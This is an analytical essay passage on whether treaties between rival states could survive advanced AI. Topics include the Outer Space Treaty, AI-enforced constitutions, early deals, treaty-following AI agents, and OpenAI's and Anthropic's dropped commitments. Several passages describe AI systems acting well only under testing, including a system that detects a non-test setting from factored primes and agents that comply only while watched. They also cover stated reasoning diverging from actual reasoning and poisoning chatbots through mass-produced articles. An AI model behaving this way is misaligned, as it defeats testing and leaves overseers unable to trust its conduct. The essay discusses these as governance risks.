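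If they are right, A would still need its officials, taxpayers and soldiers for a long time. Courts and parliaments could adapt to each change, and A and B would have many chances to revise their treaty. B might avoid a war but accept worse terms at each revision, as in the slow version of Fearon's model.

This view is mainly about how quickly organisations change, so rapid progress in AI's abilities since 2025 does not refute it. Kulveit and colleagues give a better reason to doubt it, which is that competition may replace slow organisations with faster ones. That pressure is strong among companies but weaker inside a government, where a foreign ministry can be ten years behind the best available technology and still have no competitor at home.

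But some uses of AI do not depend on wide adoption. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were copies of a model that OpenAI had not released. A government could use a powerful system in one secret military programme while its hospitals and courts changed very little. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it raises separate problems. Their argument is therefore less reassuring about A's military than about its economy.

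Slow adoption could even be bad for B if it were uneven. If A's armed forces took five years to automate, but its courts and parliament took thirty to learn how to supervise them, A's leaders would control automated forces for 25 years without adequate oversight.

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with some of their main critics, the *AI 2027* forecasters, who expect much faster change. They agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it soon, but they disagreed about how likely that was. The two sides therefore disagree less about the treaty than the titles suggest, because both can accept that ordinary institutions would cope with slow change but might not cope with very fast change.

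### What to watch for

Several of these disagreements turn on conditions that people could observe before A faces a decision about the province.

| Condition | The old rules are more likely to keep their effect if | They are less likely to if |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of advanced AI | Many actors have it, at varying levels | One actor is far ahead, or a few strong ones stand clearly apart |
| Law for AI systems | People and AIs use the same courts and can enforce contracts with each other | Each group has its own law |
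| Value of human work | Wages stay well above what people need to live | Wages fall while AIs compete with people for land and energy |
| Government revenue | Most of it still depends on people's work and spending | Most of it comes from a few AI companies |
| Use of force | An operation needs thousands of people who could refuse | A few dozen people and their AI systems can carry it out |
| Pace of adoption | Courts and parliaments keep up with the armed forces | The armed forces automate many years earlier |

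Wages and tax revenue are the easiest to track because most governments publish figures, but they could be misleading through most of a fast transition. A's army might no longer need people while A's economy still employed nearly everyone. For B, the number of people A needs for an invasion is probably the most important item in the table, and A has good reason to keep it secret.

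## Can agreements made now be built to bind later?

State B cannot count on seeing the danger coming, so it may want to bind state A while the two still need each other. But A can promise restraint today and have less reason to keep its word once it is stronger, which is known as the commitment problem. Some people hope that rules set early will last on their own, while others want to use AI to hold A to its promise.

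### The precedent of outer space

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people cannot leave every problem to the very capable AI of the future, because some opportunities, including the chance to set precedents, will close before it exists. For example, governments are now working out norms on autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse think norms set now could last through a period of very fast AI progress. As evidence that early rules last, they note that the last significant agreement on space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

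That agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or claiming the Moon and other celestial bodies as territory. The treaty has remained in force for decades, but to show that it still restrains states, we would need cases where a state could have gained by breaking it but complied.

The Moon landings may be an early case of a state respecting a rule against claiming territory while it held a monopoly. Between 1969 and 1972 the United States was the only country that could land people on the Moon. Its astronauts planted flags there, and Congress passed a law stating that the flags were not a claim of sovereignty. But the United States had no use for lunar territory, and claiming it would have caused a quarrel.

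The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was also easy to keep, because such weapons would have cost more and been less accurate than ordinary missiles. The Soviet Union did deploy a missile that could enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit, but American officials decided that this did not break the treaty. The ban may now be facing a harder test. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied that it planned to put nuclear weapons in space, but it vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban.

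States have already begun to read the treaty narrowly where they see a chance of profit. It forbids national claims to territory but does not address whether companies may keep what they mine. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they mine from asteroids, and several other countries have passed similar laws. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, notes that it is still unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty.

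The treaty therefore seems to have lasted mainly because states seldom wanted to do what it forbids. Advanced AI could change that. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country whose robots could collect even a little of the rest might turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Any party can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

Early rules may still be worth having, because states will often accept a limit on something they don't expect to be able to do. MacAskill suggests that future space agreements include a clause requiring international consent for any claim outside the solar system, and thinks it might meet little resistance. That is probably right, but if a government accepts a rule because it seems irrelevant, that doesn't show it would obey the rule once it mattered.

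### Rules that machines enforce

A more ambitious idea is to create an agreement and its enforcer together. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it possible to create institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. They claim that this is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it. In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill describes how a dominant state could use such an institution to preserve a constitution.

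1. The state trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the system the power to do so. The system might run the country, or all military and police robots might follow the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that do not.
3. It stores copies of the system in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all. Error correction of the kind that computers already use keeps the copies exact.
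4. As the working systems learn and change, it restarts the original and asks whether they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

A restarted system would know nothing of what had happened since its training, and its judgment of a case might depend on how someone explained the new world to it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting many copies, briefing each one differently and letting them discuss the case or vote. If each of 11 copies has a 10 per cent chance of misreading a rule, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority misreads it is about 1 in 3,400. But identical copies will often make the same mistake, which voting would not correct.

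Testing could also miss a disloyal system, which might behave well until it saw something that no tester could have produced. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a very large number with its two prime factors. The factors are extremely hard to find but easy to check by multiplying, so a system that saw them could infer that it was probably not in a test. Finnveden and colleagues hope that tools for reading a system's internal workings would expose such a plan. They are confident that an institution could preserve a goal exactly and defend itself, but less sure that its AI systems would stay loyal.

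The argument also assumes that one institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Such an institution could ban rival AI systems and test its own for as long as it liked. Neither A nor B has that dominance. MacAskill thinks two countries could still have a treaty enforced by AI, but they would need a verifiable agreement that every military and police system in both countries follows the treaty.

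Verification on that scale would be very demanding. Suppose A declares 10,000 armed robots, of which 100 secretly ignore the treaty. Inspectors who test 300 at random and judge each one correctly have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100, but they cannot find robots that A did not declare. They also need to know that A will not change the software after they leave, and that what they see inside a system determines how it will act. MacAskill says only that future advances should make this possible in principle.

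### Lock-in escape velocity

A treaty that lasted ten years might be enough if the parties used those years to build something stronger. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", the process described earlier in which a government uses each secure period to win a longer one.

Whether the arrangement lasts depends on how its risk of failure changes from one stage to the next. Suppose the first stage lasts about ten years and has a 10 per cent chance of failure, and each later stage is twice as long as the one before. If the chance of failure halves with each stage, the arrangement has an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If it stays at 10 per cent, the arrangement has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and will eventually fail.

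Finnveden and colleagues add that the builders would not need all the technology at the start, or have to decide at once exactly what to preserve. So a modest treaty between A and B could be worth signing even if nobody yet knows how to make it permanent. They could start by inspecting a few data centres and use what they learn to design better checks before either state has a decisive strategic advantage, though A could use the same years to make its own dominance permanent.

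MacAskill's example of the American founders shows that how long an agreement lasts can depend on later events its makers can't control. The founders' values might last extremely long if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and then builds AI-enforced institutions on them. Later Americans also kept the constitution going by changing it, which an AI enforcer of the original text might not have allowed.

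### Deals before anyone knows the winner

MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason to act early. As long as neither side knows who will win, each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Forethought's essay on early deals works through an example with two powers, one of which will end up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1.

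In the gamble described earlier, a power has even odds of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or 1 unit, a difference of four tenfold increases. If it values every tenfold increase equally, it would accept a certain 100 units in place of the gamble. An even split would give it 5,000.

If A's chance of winning is p, A will accept any guaranteed amount above 10^(4p), and B will accept any guaranteed amount above 10^(4(1 − p)). The gain from making a deal is what remains after subtracting both minimums from the total.

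| A's chance of winning | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Gain left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,980 | 2.5 | 6,020 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | None |

A will accept an even split until its chance of winning passes about 92 per cent. Above that, a deal is still possible, but only if B takes less than half. Once A is certain to win, it has nothing to insure against, so anything it gives B is a loss.

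Waiting therefore reduces the gain from an agreement. If the odds are even now but will be 90 to 10 in favor of one side or the other next year, a year's delay cuts the gain from 9,800 to 6,020. The side that is ahead may still want to wait for a better bargain, but the other side can offer it a larger share to sign now.

These results depend on how leaders value gains and judge their chances of winning. If A's ministers valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to them, and they would slightly prefer it to an even split. Both rivals may also be overconfident. If A and B each believed they had a 95 per cent chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and there would not be enough for both.

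The larger difficulty is that a deal can be good for both sides when they sign it and bad for the winner afterwards. According to the essay, an early deal can be worth making even if it is not certain to hold. This is true if signing is harmless, but B might have to slow its own AI programme to comply. Suppose slowing down would cut B's chance of winning from 50 to 20 per cent if A was secretly racing. B should then sign only if it is at least 41 per cent sure that A will keep the deal.

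Besides having the two powers grow in step, the essay suggests several ways to make a deal hold. One is to have the deal cover only the next 20 years or so and then renegotiate. This limits the harm from a bad agreement, but whichever side is stronger by then will get better terms, so both may race to become the stronger one.

States could also install AI systems that punish a breach automatically, even when their leaders would rather not. The Soviet Union built a crude version called Dead Hand, which could help launch a nuclear strike after an attack had killed the leadership. AI could match the punishment to the offence. A state could even install a system to punish its own breaches. But the other side would have to check what that system would do, and a false alarm could start the war that the deal was meant to prevent.

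A and B could also jointly build an AI-controlled armed force to enforce the deal against either of them. In the past, either side could have taken over such a force by bribing or capturing its commanders. An AI force might be harder to corrupt if both sides had designed and inspected it. It would have to stay stronger than A, so the deal would need to limit A's growth or let the force grow too.

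The last option is to merge some functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, for many of them, currency. Goldstein and Salib have proposed that rival powers develop the most advanced AI together. This seems the most promising idea because it would prevent any one power from gaining a lead, rather than relying on restraining the leader afterwards. However, European states took decades to merge even a few functions. The essay's conclusion is fairly uncertain about whether a deal on this scale is possible, but more hopeful than not.

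### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A and B could build treaty compliance into the AI agents that do their ordinary work, rather than create a new enforcer. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose agents that would loyally carry out their government's instructions but refuse any goal or action that would breach a particular treaty. Such an agent would help A's army guard the border and move supplies, but would refuse to plan the seizure of B's province.

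Before acting, the agent would look for treaty provisions that its plan might breach and consider what they could mean. If the text was unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitral body set up under the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the plan was to breach the treaty and refuse to carry it out if the risk was higher than the treaty allowed. It could also suggest a lawful alternative.

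This could make some agreements easier to reach. States often reject inspections because inspectors might learn their secrets, and a reliable agent would need less monitoring. It would also help an honest government prove its honesty. If A's agent were loyal but ignored the law, it might break a treaty because it thought A would benefit, and B could not tell whether A had ordered the violation.

The agents would interpret the treaty first, though only to decide their own conduct. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having them apply the Vienna Convention's usual rules, which give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Or the parties could write special rules and give a joint body the last word. Suppose the treaty keeps A's "armed forces" out of the province, and A wants to send armed guards with a mining company. A neutral judge might call this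 a breach, but a lawyer for A's government could defend it. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would use agents that ignored their own government's interests, so A's agents might well agree with the lawyer.

A could also exploit the agents' tolerance for legal risk. If agents may take any action with no more than a 5 per cent chance of being a breach, A could order 20 separate actions that each carry a 5 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is a breach is 64 per cent. To prevent this, the agents would have to judge A's conduct as a whole.

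Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss several other ways in which a state could evade the treaty.

| Method of evasion | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|
| Giving the forbidden task to another department's agents | Cover every agent that the state uses, or every agent that runs on its territory |
| Prompting the agents to argue that treaties bind only states, so they are free to act | State in the treaty that it covers the agents and that their acts count as acts of the state |
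| Flooding the internet with false evidence of how states interpret the treaty | Let agents rely only on records that both parties have authenticated |
| Using agents that follow the treaty only while someone is watching | No reliable safeguard yet |

The third method already has a parallel in propaganda. In 2025 researchers found that a pro-Russian network was producing as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence what chatbots say. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time.

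The fourth is the most serious for B. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written version can differ from what produced the answer. In one test, models correctly described how lawyers identify unwritten international law, then used a different method to reach their conclusions. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that current agents are too unreliable for their plan. They suggest governments might settle for agents that reach acceptable conclusions in every test, even if nobody can confirm how. That might be enough for a fishing treaty, but B's survival would depend on a situation no test had reproduced.

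Even an AI agent that follows a treaty perfectly binds A only while A uses it. If A's leaders can retrain the agents or replace them with ones that never learned the treaty, they can break the treaty as they could before, perhaps after a few months' delay. The delay helps if B can see what is happening and respond. If B cannot respond, the treaty binds A only if A is unable to switch the agents off, and few governments would agree to that.

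### What happened to AI companies' promises

AI companies have already made promises that were meant to bind them once AI became more powerful or more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2019 it set up a company that could take outside investment. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. OpenAI wanted to share the wealth if AGI produced far more of it than any company had ever earned.

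OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits in October 2025, before the cap had ever taken effect and while the company was still making losses. The company now has ordinary shares. The non-profit received about 26 per cent of them, with a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate AGI but not when there were many competitors. The company also needed enormous sums, and investors wanted a normal structure. Critics, including some former employees, objected that the change would give investors wealth that OpenAI had promised to humanity.

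Suppose, for illustration, that investors put in $10 billion and their returns were capped at 100 times that, or $1 trillion. If the company paid out $1 trillion, the non-profit would get nothing under the cap and $260 billion with a 26 per cent stake. If it paid out $10 trillion, the non-profit would get $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion with the stake, leaving aside any extra shares. The new arrangement therefore leaves the non-profit worse off in the extreme case the cap was designed for, although it is better in ordinary times.

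OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control of the company, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The promise of non-profit control survived, and it was the one that outsiders had the legal power to defend and chose to insist on.

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the development of more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones went ahead. It still promised to publish safety plans and regular reports on risk.

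Critics can answer that competition was foreseeable in 2023, so a promise that could not survive it was never worth much. Anthropic can fairly reply that keeping a bad promise would not have made anyone safer. But A's ministers could argue much the same about B, saying that if A does not take the province, a less scrupulous power will.

These two well-known cases may not be typical, because broken promises attract more attention than kept ones. The companies also made their promises largely to the public, which had no easy way to retaliate, so the promises were closer to a declaration by A than to a treaty with B. Still, both companies changed course within seven years under commercial pressure alone. Anthropic might have found it easier to keep a promise to pause if its rivals had kept one too, since it would not have fallen behind.

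### The danger of binding too early

Some promises should expire. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and this was one of the few clauses it also shielded from amendment until then. Congress imposed a ban on the first day it could. If the clause had been permanent and a machine had enforced it, later Americans might have had no lawful way to stop the trade.

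People may also sign away things whose value they do not understand. The essay on early deals describes how the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers cheaply almost at once. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. B's government could make a similar mistake if it gave up its claim to resources in space for help with this year's budget. The essay suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10 per cent of their future resources, and letting a trusted AI system cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them.

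MacAskill recommends a simpler precaution, which is to have major new laws and institutions lapse after a fixed period unless people renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. He also cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. MacAskill thinks this approach suits questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have.

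The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set aside seven countries' claims to parts of the continent and banned military activity there. It also allowed any state with voting rights to call a conference to review the treaty once it had been in force for thirty years. According to the essay on early deals, the founders included this provision partly because they did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be, and the treaty might have been impossible without it.

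Parties to the Antarctic Treaty have been able to call a review conference since 1991, but none has. That year they agreed to ban mining, in a protocol that they can review from 2048. So a review date does not have to weaken a rule. But nobody had found anything in Antarctica worth the expense of extracting, so this was another rule that was fairly easy to keep.

A treaty with a review date is safer for B than one with an expiry date, provided that A still minds being seen to break its word. If the treaty expires after 20 years unless both states renew it, A only has to wait and then refuse to renew. If the treaty is reviewed after 20 years but continues unless both states agree to change it, A has to persuade B or openly break its word.

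Timing is also difficult, because twenty years may be far too long if AI compresses decades of change into a few years. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead end after computers had done a certain amount of work, or that a rule could start to apply after an event such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A and B could agree to review their treaty as soon as either had an AI system above a certain level of ability. But if A passed that level, it would know before B did, and could delay telling B until the review no longer mattered.
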